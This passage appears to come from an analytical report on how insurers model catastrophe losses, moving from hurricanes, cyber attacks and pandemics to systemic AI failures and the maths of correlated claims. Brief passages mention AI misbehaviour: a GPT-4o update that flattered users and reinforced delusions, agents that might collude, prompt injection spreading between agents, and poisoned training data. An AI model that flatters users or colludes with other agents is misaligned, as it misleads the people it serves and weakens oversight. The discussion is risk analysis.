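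Three weeks after the NotPetya attack, before anyone knew its cost, Lloyd's of London and Cyence published loss estimates for a similar event, a mass attack through a flaw in widely used software. For the "large" version of this scenario, they estimated $9.7 billion in total damage and $762 million in insured losses. NotPetya did about that much total damage, but it cost insurers more than $3 billion, according to Property Claim Services, which compiles industry losses. The match on total damage may be luck, since the estimate for the extreme version was $28.7 billion. The insured losses differed because Lloyd's and Cyence were estimating losses to cyber policies, while most of the NotPetya claims fell on property policies that did not mention malware.

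Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property cover for the 2017 NotPetya attack. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and several governments had blamed the Russian military. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. A modeller in 2017 could have simulated the malware perfectly and still misestimated the insured loss by a factor of four.

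Insurers have since rewritten many of those policies to cover or exclude cyber losses explicitly. In the PRA's 2022 test, silent cover accounted for only 7% of losses. But the PRA also asked insurers what would happen if important exclusions failed in a ransomware outbreak. Of the 28 insurers, 13 reported extra losses, and the increase was between 20% and 125% for the middle half of those 13.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, grounding flights and closing hospital departments. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers needed manual repair.

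Within weeks, CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion. The final total is uncertain because insurers don't usually publish their claims by event. That December, Pain wrote that the losses were unlikely to trigger any of the recent cyber catastrophe bonds, so the estimates at least correctly implied that insurers could absorb the event easily.

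The modellers made these estimates after the outage, when they already knew its cause, date and extent, yet CyberCube's range was still nearly fourfold. Much of the difficulty again came from the contracts. Many policies pay only after a waiting period of several hours, and some customers had recovered by then. Not every cyber policy covers accidental failures, either. Pain reports that some bond investors hadn't realised accidents could be covered at all. Investors could similarly overlook their exposure to a faulty AI update.

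### Simulating a pandemic

Pandemic modellers have a better theory of how the hazard spreads. The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered or died. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N,

where β measures how easily the disease passes between people. If a share γ of the infected recover or die each day, then one case in a wholly susceptible population causes R₀ = β/γ others on average. When nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies

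z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

In a simple epidemic model, a disease with R₀ = 1.5 infects 58% of the population, and one with R₀ = 2 infects 80%. If the disease kills 0.3% of those it infects, about 0.17% of the population dies in the first case and 0.24% in the second. Commercial models add age groups, air travel and vaccines, then simulate thousands of hypothetical diseases. The exposure data list the insurer's customers by age and country. The contract terms are easy to model because a life policy pays a fixed sum when someone dies, usually regardless of the cause.

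The hardest part is estimating how often such losses will occur. Swiss Re sponsored the first extreme-mortality bond, Vita Capital, in 2003. Its investors would begin to lose their $400 million if a weighted death rate across five countries rose above 130% of its 2002 level, and would lose everything at 150%. Modellers of such bonds used centuries of pandemic history to estimate the chance of that. One list includes 31 possible influenza pandemics since 1580, a rate of about 7% a year. Historians with stricter criteria count about 14 in 500 years, or about 3% a year.

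Most of those pandemics were too mild to matter to a bondholder. The exception was 1918, when the American death rate rose from 14.0 to 18.1 per thousand, an increase of 29%. A repeat would have come close to the level at which Vita's investors began to lose money. If 1918 was the worst pandemic in the 423 years before the bond, the yearly probability of one that severe is about 0.24%. If it was only the worst of the previous century, the probability is 1%. The historical record is not enough to determine which estimate is more accurate, and the bond's expected loss depends heavily on which one is used.

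### What COVID-19 showed

Insurers had a fairly good idea of how many people a severe pandemic might kill. The European Union's insurance rules, in force since 2016, require life insurers to be able to survive a year in which an extra 0.15% of their customers die. Regulators intended this as a 1-in-200-year event. In the United States, deaths rose from 2.85 million in 2019 to 3.38 million in 2020, an increase equal to 0.16% of the population. People with life insurance are healthier than average, so insurers' losses were smaller.

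The models were less accurate about who would die and when, so a model that was right about total deaths could still have been badly wrong about claims in the third quarter of 2021. Most deaths in 2020 were among older people, who tend to have little life cover. The Delta variant then hit people of working age in 2021. In the third quarter, American insurers that cover employees through their employers received about twice the expected claims for people aged 35 to 44, according to the Society of Actuaries.

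The larger surprise came from policies that don't cover deaths. Swiss Re set aside about $3.9 billion for COVID-19 in 2020, only about $1 billion of it for life and health reinsurance. Most of the rest was for cancelled events, closed businesses and other commercial losses.

The epidemic equations could not have predicted the lost income, because it resulted from government decisions. When a government orders restaurants to close, fewer people die but businesses lose more income, so death claims can fall while claims for lost income rise. A modeller who assumed that people would carry on as normal would overestimate the death claims and miss most of the claims for lost income.

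Whether insurers owed anything for a closed restaurant then depended on the policy's wording and the country whose courts interpreted it. Britain's financial regulator took a sample of wordings to court, in a case it thought could affect 370,000 policyholders. The Supreme Court ruled largely in the policyholders' favour in January 2021. American courts mostly sided with insurers, reasoning that a virus does not cause "direct physical loss or damage" to a building. Many American policies had also excluded viruses since 2006, after the SARS outbreak.

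In May 2020, Lloyd's estimated that the pandemic would cost the world's insurers $107 billion in claims that year. By early 2022, the broker Howden had counted about $44 billion of reported losses. Capital markets had already used mortality models, including for the World Bank's pandemic bond, which paid out in 2020. But there was almost no comparable modelling of business interruption to check against the actual losses, since most insurers thought they had not sold cover for business interruption caused by a pandemic.

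### When the hazard changes

All of these methods use the past to estimate the coming year, which is a problem if the hazard is changing. Modellers have three main ways to deal with this.

One is to reweight history. Each simulated storm i in the catalogue has a yearly rate λᵢ, and the modeller multiplies it by a weight:

new rate = wᵢ × λᵢ.

Storms typical of warm oceans might get a weight of 1.3 if the modeller expects warm oceans over the next few years. In 2006, after Katrina and two very active seasons, RMS adopted a five-year outlook of this kind, which raised modelled hurricane losses by about 40% on average across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast. No major hurricane struck the United States until Harvey in August 2017, almost 12 years after the last one. The adjustment may still have been reasonable, since a quiet decade can be luck. But insurers had paid for it long before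 anyone could tell whether it was right, even though modellers understand hurricanes better than any other catastrophe.

Modellers can also build a new catalogue, which the industry calls a climate-conditioned event set, by simulating storms under the sea temperatures and winds from a climate model. It can include storms unlike any in the old catalogue, whereas reweighting only changes the rates of storms already there. Simulating new storms depends on a physical theory that remains true as the climate warms. It also doesn't account for changes other than climate. Guy Carpenter (2026) lists economic factors and population growth alongside trends in the hazard as reasons for rising insured losses.

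Catastrophe bonds deal with change partly through a yearly reset. The modelling firm reruns the model on the sponsor's current policies and moves the attachment point to keep the expected loss about the same. If the sponsor of the invented bond sold 10% more policies in the same places, its attachment point would move from $500 million to about $550 million. The reset protects investors from growth in the sponsor's business but usually not from a change in the hazard, because the parties normally fix the model version when they issue the bond.

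Vendors of cyber risk models update them often but have no equivalent of the climate model. In the 2024 versions that Pain describes, two of the three vendors raised their estimates of losses from ransomware and cloud outages because the threat had worsened. The third deleted some of its most severe scenarios, and its estimates of extreme losses fell sharply.

AI has made this problem harder. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without expert help. Currat and colleagues report that it produced working attacks on a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, while its predecessor had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Insurers that sold one-year cyber policies that January had priced them with loss models built before such a tool existed. A vendor can respond by doubling the rate of every ransomware scenario, but Currat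 and colleagues warn that existing scenarios may not include one AI model exploiting thousands of flaws in connected systems at once. They also find no agreement on whether the shortage of data makes cyber insurance too cheap or too expensive. AI's net effect on losses is also uncertain, because it could improve defences as well as attacks.

### A scorecard

Modellers have estimated physical damage and deaths more accurately than the claims that follow. Their estimates have been least accurate where the loss depended on a government order or on how a court would interpret a contract.

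| Event | Estimated fairly well beforehand | Missed or very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Long-run frequency of landfalls; wind damage | Levee failure in Katrina; the quiet years after 2005 |
| NotPetya | Rough scale of total damage, perhaps by luck | Claims on property policies; failure of the war exclusion |
| CrowdStrike | That one supplier could disrupt thousands of companies | Which policies covered an accident; insured loss, even afterwards |
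| COVID-19 deaths | Rough scale of extra deaths in the first year | Deaths among working-age people in 2021 |
| COVID-19 business interruption | Very little | Government closures; court rulings on policy wording |

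## Estimating losses from systemic AI failures

A catastrophe model for AI needs the same four parts as a hurricane model: events, exposure, damage and contract terms. Modellers can borrow some of this from cyber models, but much of it doesn't exist yet. In July, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues were still urging modelling firms to begin work on formal AI catastrophe scenarios (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, July 2026). Their report, led by AIUC with contributors from insurers, AI developers and universities, lists the main ways many AI policies could pay out at once.

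### Events that could hit many policies

Cloud outages are the easiest systemic AI failures to model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing behind AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Cyber modellers have simulated large outages for years and can add the businesses whose agents would stop working to an existing scenario. But the cost of even a real outage is hard to estimate. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, puts the cost of a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider at between $5 billion and $15 billion.

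A fault in a popular application could also reach all its users. Researchers found a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked customer data. Security researchers have caught most known flaws of this kind before criminals exploited them widely, so modellers have mostly near misses to work from rather than actual losses.

The same can happen in a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which other companies build their applications. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Providers also retire old models, which can change the risk for many businesses at once.

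Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep a backup with a second provider, and that each provider runs several model families with different weaknesses. A backup protects well against an outage because the developer can see that the model has stopped. It helps much less if the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because somebody has to notice the errors before switching to the backup.

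Some weaknesses affect models from every provider. An attacker might poison training data that several developers use, or write a prompt injection (text that hijacks an agent's instructions) that spreads from agent to agent. So far such attacks exist only as research demonstrations. Developers also rebuild much of their software every few months, so claims from a hidden flaw have less time to accumulate than asbestos claims did.

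If an appeal court widened the liability of companies that use AI, claims could rise on thousands of policies, which could cause a systemic loss without any change in the technology. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024, so courts will have many opportunities to change liability rules.

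The least understood failures come from large numbers of agents interacting. Agents might collude, work against each other or fail to coordinate, even if each one behaves well when tested alone. Trading algorithms have caused stock market crashes in this way. In early 2023 users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. No failure of this kind has caused a catastrophic loss. Trout and colleagues think that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

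A modeller could write a scenario for each of these causes. Estimating a yearly rate for each is much harder, because only cloud outages have a useful record. The rates can also jump without any fault in an AI system. For example, Claude Mythos Preview worked as intended, but its ability to find software flaws still changed the risk for everyone who ran that software.

### Counting who is exposed

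Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of foundation model deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Knowing that the market is this concentrated isn't enough to estimate a loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, 800 of them use one of the three providers, and a provider's failure costs each of its users $1 million. One provider's failure would cost the insurer $267 million if the 800 are split evenly, but $500 million if 500 of them use that provider. The insurer's customers may also differ from the market as a whole. If it specialises in law firms, for example, nearly all of them might use the same legal assistant.

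Trout and colleagues list basic measurements that nobody systematically collects. These include what share of agents rely on the same model providers, cloud services, tools and data sources, and which agents deal with each other. Insurers probably find model providers even harder to identify than cloud providers, because a company may not know whose model runs inside the accounting software it buys, and the software's maker can switch models without telling anyone.

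Insurers also can't rely on spreading their policies across regions, as they do for hurricanes. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's view that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time.

Exposure is also growing fast. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, and usage often jumps when a company moves an agent from a trial into daily work. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to follow the volume of AI use, as well as revenue or headcount. If an insurer measures exposure once a year, as it might for houses, its estimate could be several times too low before the next measurement.

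### Turning a failure into a claim

Engineers have curves that relate wind speed to damage, but nobody has a similar curve for what a company loses when its AI agent gives wrong answers for three days. The loss depends on what the agent is allowed to do, such as drafting emails or moving money, and on how quickly somebody catches the mistake.

Testing can partly replace these curves. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test scores in place of missing claims data, then adjust the premium for each system's design and safeguards. A simple version for a customer service agent would be

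expected yearly loss = n × f × u × c,

where n is the number of tasks a year, f is the share in which the agent makes a harmful error, u is the share of those errors that safeguards miss, and c is the average cost of a claim. With a million tasks, an error in 1 of every 10,000, safeguards that miss 10% of errors and claims of $5,000, the agent makes 100 errors, 10 of them turn into claims, and the expected loss is $50,000.

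Some evidence suggests that tests can separate good risks from bad ones. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability, the results differed greatly between developers, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer could use such results to set each developer's premium for copyright cover.

Tests are much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a harmful error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a year would make about 300 harmful errors. Testing one agent also doesn't show how many others would fail on the same day.

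Gallagher Re makes a similar criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Rosanes reports that benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether its failures coincide with others. Developers also tune models to do well on known benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Insurers can't test a model at all if its developer restricts access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

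Low policy limits simplify the estimate by capping the insurer's worst possible loss, but exclusions make the likely loss harder to calculate. Some policies don't cover failures that start with the model provider. Suppose an agent starts paying the wrong suppliers shortly after a model update. Under such a policy, the insurer owes nothing if the update caused the mistake, but it may owe the full limit if the company's careless instructions did. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers can't enforce these exclusions without detailed logs of what the agent did. A modeller therefore has to guess how many excluded claims the insurer would end up paying.

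### Estimating frequency without past losses

Incident databases give a rough idea of the trend. AIUC combined public databases, lawsuits and developers' disclosures into an index of AI incidents and compared it with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold annually. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years.

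That fall suggests that AI is becoming more reliable in routine work, or that people are learning where they can trust it. But the index combines very different kinds of incident, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are getting more expensive. In 2025, for example, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer's losses could still rise if the largest claims grow faster than the error rate falls.

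Expert surveys can address events that have never happened, but their answers are hard to use in contracts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. An underwriter needs the chance of a defined loss in the next one to three years, which a probability for the whole future doesn't provide. Experts also disagree about much more familiar events, such as the week-long cloud outage in the PRA's 2022 test.

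Insurers estimate losses better when someone specifies the event and asks only what it would cost. The US Treasury has done this for terrorism since 2016, describing an attack each year and asking insurers to estimate their losses. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack that disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced a loss estimate of more than $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. They note that nearly all the relevant insurers take part in the terrorism exercise because the law requires it, and that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

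This exercise looks like an easy way to fill in the exposure and damage parts of a catastrophe model for AI. Insurers would have to find out which providers each customer uses, and the results would show how far insurers' estimates differ. But the exercise assumes the event has happened, so it can't be used to estimate how often such events would occur.

Engineers estimate the frequency of unprecedented accidents with fault trees, which break an accident into the failures it requires. Suppose a harmful model update reaches customers only if it gets past three checks, and each check misses 5% of harmful updates. If the checks fail independently, one harmful update in 8,000 gets through. But if a single blind spot defeats all three checks 1% of the time, about one in 100 gets through, or roughly 80 times as many. AI developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, and models with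 similar training may well share blind spots that an analyst could easily leave out of the tree.

### How well nuclear insurers did

The best-known use of fault trees was the Rasmussen report, a 1975 government study. It estimated one serious reactor accident per 20,000 reactor-years, while nuclear insurers estimated about one per 400. Trout and colleagues credit the insurers with "remarkable accuracy" from the 1970s on and hope AI insurers can be as accurate.

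The claim rests largely on one calculation. The insurers themselves did not state a probability. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked backwards from the premiums, using a formula equivalent to

P × A = R × F × (1 − N) / S.

Here P is the yearly probability of a loss that uses up the whole policy, R is the premium, F is the share of expected losses from such events, N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, and S is the policy limit. A covers everything else that affects the premium, including payment for bearing risk, investment income and refunds.

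One pool charged $1.38 million a year for a $375 million layer. With F at 75% and N at 15%, the formula gives 0.00235, or 1 in 426. Results for four insurance programmes ranged from 1 in 571 to 1 in 140. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1992 study of actual reactor incidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate than the Rasmussen report's.

These premiums date from 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. By then American commercial reactors had run for 416 or 517 reactor-years, depending on whether one counts the small early ones, with one such accident. Dividing accidents by reactor-years could have produced a figure near 1 in 400.

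An estimate from before the Three Mile Island accident is a better test. In 1973 Denenberg applied a different method to liability premiums and got 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues rejected his method because it relied on the price of the last million dollars of cover. Reactor owners had to buy all the available cover, so insurers had no particular reason to make that price match the risk. Even if his figure is right, insurers were about four times too optimistic before the accident.

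The factor A adds more uncertainty. If an insurer charged three times its expected losses to compensate for bearing risk, and nothing else affected A, a result of one accident in 426 reactor-years would mean the insurer expected one in about 1,280.

The insurers' estimate still fits the record better than the Rasmussen report's. If the report's estimate had been right, the chance of a serious accident in 517 reactor-years would have been only 2.6%. At a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, it would have been 73%. But the record shows only that insurers were probably within a factor of a few of the true rate before the accident and adjusted sensibly afterwards, which is a weaker claim than "remarkable accuracy".

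Trout also argues that insurers have priced large cyber events well, partly on the grounds that claims on American cyber policies came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya. That is weak evidence, since most NotPetya claims fell on property policies. Trout's broader point, that insurers handle risks they have recognised much better than risks they haven't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks or pandemic lockdowns, is more convincing. Insurers have recognised the risk of cloud outages, but interacting agents could well produce a kind of failure that no insurer has thought of.

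Some of the nuclear insurers' methods could work for a few large AI developers. The insurers charged more for plants that their inspections found to be badly run, and their ratings correlated with the regulator's reports.

Statistics on serious AI failures would be much worse than those on nuclear accidents. In 1981 the United States had more than 70 commercial reactors, which added more than 70 reactor-years of evidence a year, and an accident at one didn't damage the others. If the event is a serious defect at one of three model providers, only three provider-years of evidence are added each year, and reaching 517 provider-years would take more than 170 years. Counting each model release separately would give more data, but a release from 2024 may reveal little about one from 2027. Trout and colleagues see an advantage in AI's short cycle of development, use and learning, which they estimate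 at about 8 months, compared with 50 years for nuclear plants. The shorter cycle should help with common errors, but a rare defect may not appear even once before the developer replaces the system.

Nuclear insurers also covered only the first part of the losses from a catastrophe. In 1981 their liability policies paid at most $160 million per reactor, and after adjusting for inflation, their maximum cover has barely grown since 1957. Their premiums therefore don't show that anyone could price the losses from a meltdown that spread radiation over a city.

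### When the hazard grows during the contract

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Reactor accidents had a fairly steady hazard rate over a policy's term. For AI it might change a great deal before a three-year bond matures. If the yearly rate starts at h and doubles every T years, the chance of the event within t years is

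1 − exp( −h × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1) ).

With a starting rate of 1% a year, which is only an example, the formula gives:

| Hazard doubles every | Chance of loss, one-year contract | Chance of loss, three-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 12 months | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 6 months | 2.1% | 37% |
| 4 months | 3.3% | 91% |
| 3.6 months | 3.9% | 99% |

The last row uses the latest growth rate of AI capability from the evaluator METR. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

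The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) redid an important part of the analysis with less certain estimates of human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear what a doubling of the time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*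 (2026).

The bigger problem is that hazard doesn't necessarily grow as fast as capability. In the last row, the hazard rate ends the three years at 1,024 times its starting level, or about one catastrophe every five weeks. Businesses and governments would surely switch systems off or tighten controls long before that. The row illustrates the danger of applying the capability trend directly to losses and is not a forecast.

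Defences improve as well. Suppose more capable AI doubles the number of serious attacks every four months, while better security halves the share that succeed every six months. In a year, attacks double three times and the success rate halves twice, so the number of successful attacks only doubles. The three-year chance of loss is then 9.6%, down from 91% without better security. If defences improved fast enough to halve the hazard every year, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos first so they could patch their systems before a wider release.

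In AIUC's index, total incidents doubled about once a year while capability grew much faster, which is weak evidence that the hazard belongs in the 12-month row. But nearly all those incidents were minor, and nobody knows whether catastrophic ones follow the same trend. The relationship between capability and catastrophic hazard is the most important unknown in an AI loss model. A tenfold error in the starting rate matters less. With a four-month doubling time, starting at 0.1% instead of 1% still gives a 22% chance of loss over three years.

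Insurers can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing shorter contracts. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of about four over one year, but 33 over three years. Catastrophe bonds usually last about three years, and their yearly reset doesn't usually update the hazard estimate.

### Which losses can be modelled now

A wide range of loss estimates can still be useful. Investors have bought cyber catastrophe bonds even though leading models' estimates of the probability of a given loss can differ about fourfold. By that standard, insurers can already model everyday losses from a particular AI system that they have tested and can retest. The errors behind these losses happen often enough for insurers to count them, and insurers will soon be able to use claims to correct a bad estimate.

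Of the large correlated losses that insurers could still pay, only some can be estimated well enough to price. A cloud outage that stops AI agents is similar enough to existing cyber scenarios for investors to assess, provided that insurers learn which provider each customer depends on. For a faulty model update, insurers can estimate the damage from a specified scenario and cap their losses with policy limits, but they have little basis for estimating how often such updates will occur. No faulty update has caused a catastrophic insured loss in the few years since ChatGPT's release, but that record is consistent with a yearly probability of either 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss would be 50 times higher in the first case. Losses from interacting agents are even harder to estimate because nobody can yet describe the event in enough detail to estimate the damage.

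Nobody can usefully model the largest losses, such as those from a catastrophic loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted biological attack. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for damage beyond about $50 billion. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

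For losses this large, the damage is as uncertain as the frequency. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, regulators imposed tight restrictions and investors pulled out. Most of that cost would come from people's reactions to the disaster, the kind of loss that pandemic modellers estimated least accurately.

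## Adding up losses that strike together

The premium on an AI policy has to cover the expected loss and the cost of the capital behind the policy. The amount of capital an insurer needs depends on how many of its AI policies could pay out in the same year, so it can't set premiums from expected losses alone.

### The same average loss at seven times the price

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies. Each one pays $1 million or nothing and has a 1% chance of paying in a given year, so the expected loss is $10 million. European insurance rules require the insurer to be able to survive its 1-in-200-year loss. If the claims are independent, that loss is about $19 million.

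Now suppose the policyholders all depend on one AI provider, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that triggers claims on a random 80% of the policies. These failures cost $8 million a year on average. If claims from all other causes fall to $2 million a year, the total stays at $10 million and each policy still has a 1% chance of paying, but the 1-in-200-year loss is now about $800 million.

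Premiums cover the expected loss, and capital covers the rest. With the same 8% cost of capital as before, and running costs left out,

premium per policy = (expected loss + 8% × (1-in-200-year loss − expected loss)) ÷ 1,000.

The premium is about $10,700 if the claims are independent and $73,200 if they share a provider. $63,200 of the higher premium pays for capital.

Selling more policies helps only when claims are independent. With 10,000 policies, the 1-in-200-year loss on independent claims is about $127 million, so the capital needed per policy falls from $9,000 to $2,700. With a shared provider, the loss grows tenfold to $8 billion, and each policy still needs about $790,000 of capital. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) finds a milder effect, in which adding a shared loss that grows in proportion to the number of policies means an insurer needs more customers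 before pooling works.

Under the 1-in-200-year standard, a small difference in the estimated chance of failure can also greatly change the capital and premium required. If the provider's yearly chance of failure were 0.4% instead of 1%, failures would be rarer than once in 200 years and would not count toward the 1-in-200-year loss. That loss would drop from $800 million to under $10 million, and the premium to about $5,400, although the insurer could still lose $800 million. In the PRA's 2022 test, some insurers estimated that a week-long cloud outage would happen more often than once in 200 years and others less often, so they could need very different amounts of capital for the same policies.

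A regulator can avoid the cliff by measuring the average loss across the worst 0.5% of years. That average is about $640 million even when the chance of failure is 0.4%.

### Common shocks, contagion and copulas

The shared provider is a simple common-shock model, in which some claims arise separately and others come from an event that hits many policies at once. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) gives the correlation this produces. If shocks arrive at a yearly rate s, each policy has a probability p of being hit by one, and each policy's total claim rate is λ, then the correlation between two policies' claims is

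s × p² ÷ λ.

With s = 1%, p = 80% and λ = 1%, the correlation is 0.64. The formula is useful because a modeller can discuss each input with someone who knows about it. An engineer may have a view on how often a provider fails, and a survey can show how many customers would notice.

Actuaries also use common-shock models for loan defaults and mortality. *Assessing continuous common-shock risk through matrix distributions* (2025) describes a version in which several risks share an initial phase and then develop separately. Losses from a faulty AI update might follow this pattern, since every user would have the fault until the developer withdrew the update, and each would then recover at its own pace.

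Some failures spread from one victim to the next, as a malicious prompt might pass between AI agents. A modeller can represent this spread with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. If each incident directly causes m others on average, and m is below 1, one initial incident leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) incidents in total, including itself. The total is 5 if m is 0.8 and 10 if m is 0.9, so a small error in m can double the loss. If m is 1 or more, the model has no stable average, and only something outside the model, such as a patch, can be relied on to stop the spread.

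A modeller who doesn't know why losses coincide can use a copula, a function that joins separate loss distributions into a joint one. If F₁(x) is the probability that the first loss is at most x, and F₂(y) is the probability that the second is at most y, then

P(first loss ≤ x and second loss ≤ y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)),

where C is the copula. The choice of C determines how often bad years coincide. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) contrasts this top-down method, which imposes a pattern of dependence, with models that build the pattern up from common causes.

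Two popular choices are the Gaussian copula, which comes from the normal distribution, and the t-copula, which allows more joint extremes. Here is what they imply for two lines of business, with the correlation parameter set to 0.5 in both and four degrees of freedom in the t-copula:

| Probability | Gaussian copula | t-copula |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines have a worse year than their median | 33% | 33% |
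| The second has a 1-in-100-year loss, given that the first does | 13% | 29% |
| The second has a 1-in-1,000-year loss, given that the first does | 5% | 26% |

### Why calm years mislead

Those two copulas behave almost identically in ordinary years, so an insurer could choose between them only by counting the years in which both lines had a 1-in-100-year loss. The Gaussian copula implies one such year in about 775, and the t-copula one in about 350. Nobody has a record that long for any kind of insurance, and the first years of data would be useless for AI anyway.

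Calm years are just as misleading in the common-shock example. Ten years of records would probably include no provider failure and show only about two claims a year, with no sign of correlation. An insurer that set its price from those records would charge about $2,300 a policy when it needed $73,200.

Even when one failure causes several losses, the insurer may not record that they are linked. Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, point out that claims staff mainly need to know whether a policy covers a loss. The cause may be mentioned only in a phone call or a scanned forensic report and never entered in the database.

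They measured the effect with an invented portfolio of ten companies that suffer an average of 55 incidents a year, most of them from shared events. If the insurer correctly links every incident to its cause, it estimates a 1-in-200-year total of 113 incidents. If it has only a 50% chance of linking each incident, the estimate falls to 90, and if it treats all incidents as separate, the estimate falls to 76. The average is 55 in all three cases, so the insurer still estimates the expected claims on each policy correctly. An insurer that treats all incidents as separate can therefore look well run for years while holding about a third less capital than it needs for a 1-in-200-year loss.

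Some shared causes of loss are easier to identify than others. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange in early 2021, the news coverage was heavy and the dates were fairly clear. Flaws in the Windows print service that year were harder to trace, because an attacker could enter through the print service and do damage later in another system. A fault in an AI model that sits unseen inside a company's accounting software would probably be more like the print service flaws.

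Because the data are so poor, modellers mostly assume how losses depend on one another. In *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, Lopez and Nkameni (2026) built a portfolio of 5,000 companies and five cloud providers, and they say they chose plausible values for how often two providers fail together. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* describes a survey of 93 security experts on malware and cloud outages, which the reinsurer and CyberCube ran to fill gaps in the data.

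### The nondiversification trap

Sharing AI risks among many insurers could help cover losses that are too big for one of them. However, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show that insurers may refuse to share catastrophe risks even when the market as a whole has enough capital.

A toy example (much simpler than their model) shows how. Suppose each insurer has $1 billion of capital and faces an independent 1% yearly chance of an $8 billion loss. Insurers can pool their capital and share all losses equally. The pool fails when its losses exceed its capital:

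| Insurers in the pool | Yearly chance that the pool fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 7 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Four insurers that pool their capital have $4 billion, which is too little to cover one disaster, so a disaster at any member bankrupts them all. A pool of ten can pay for one disaster and fails only if there are two. Every insurer would be safer in a pool of ten, but the second, third and fourth to join would each make their own position worse, so the pool may never form if they can't all join at once.

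Limited liability means that an insurer on its own can lose no more than its $1 billion, and its customers bear the other $7 billion. In a pool of four, the insurer's shareholders would lose their whole stake almost four times as often, so they have good reason to stay out. Ibragimov and his co-authors conclude that a central agency could help by getting insurers to join together.

The trap also needs heavy tails, meaning that enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones. A common way to describe this is a power law,

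P(loss > x) ≈ constant ÷ x^α,

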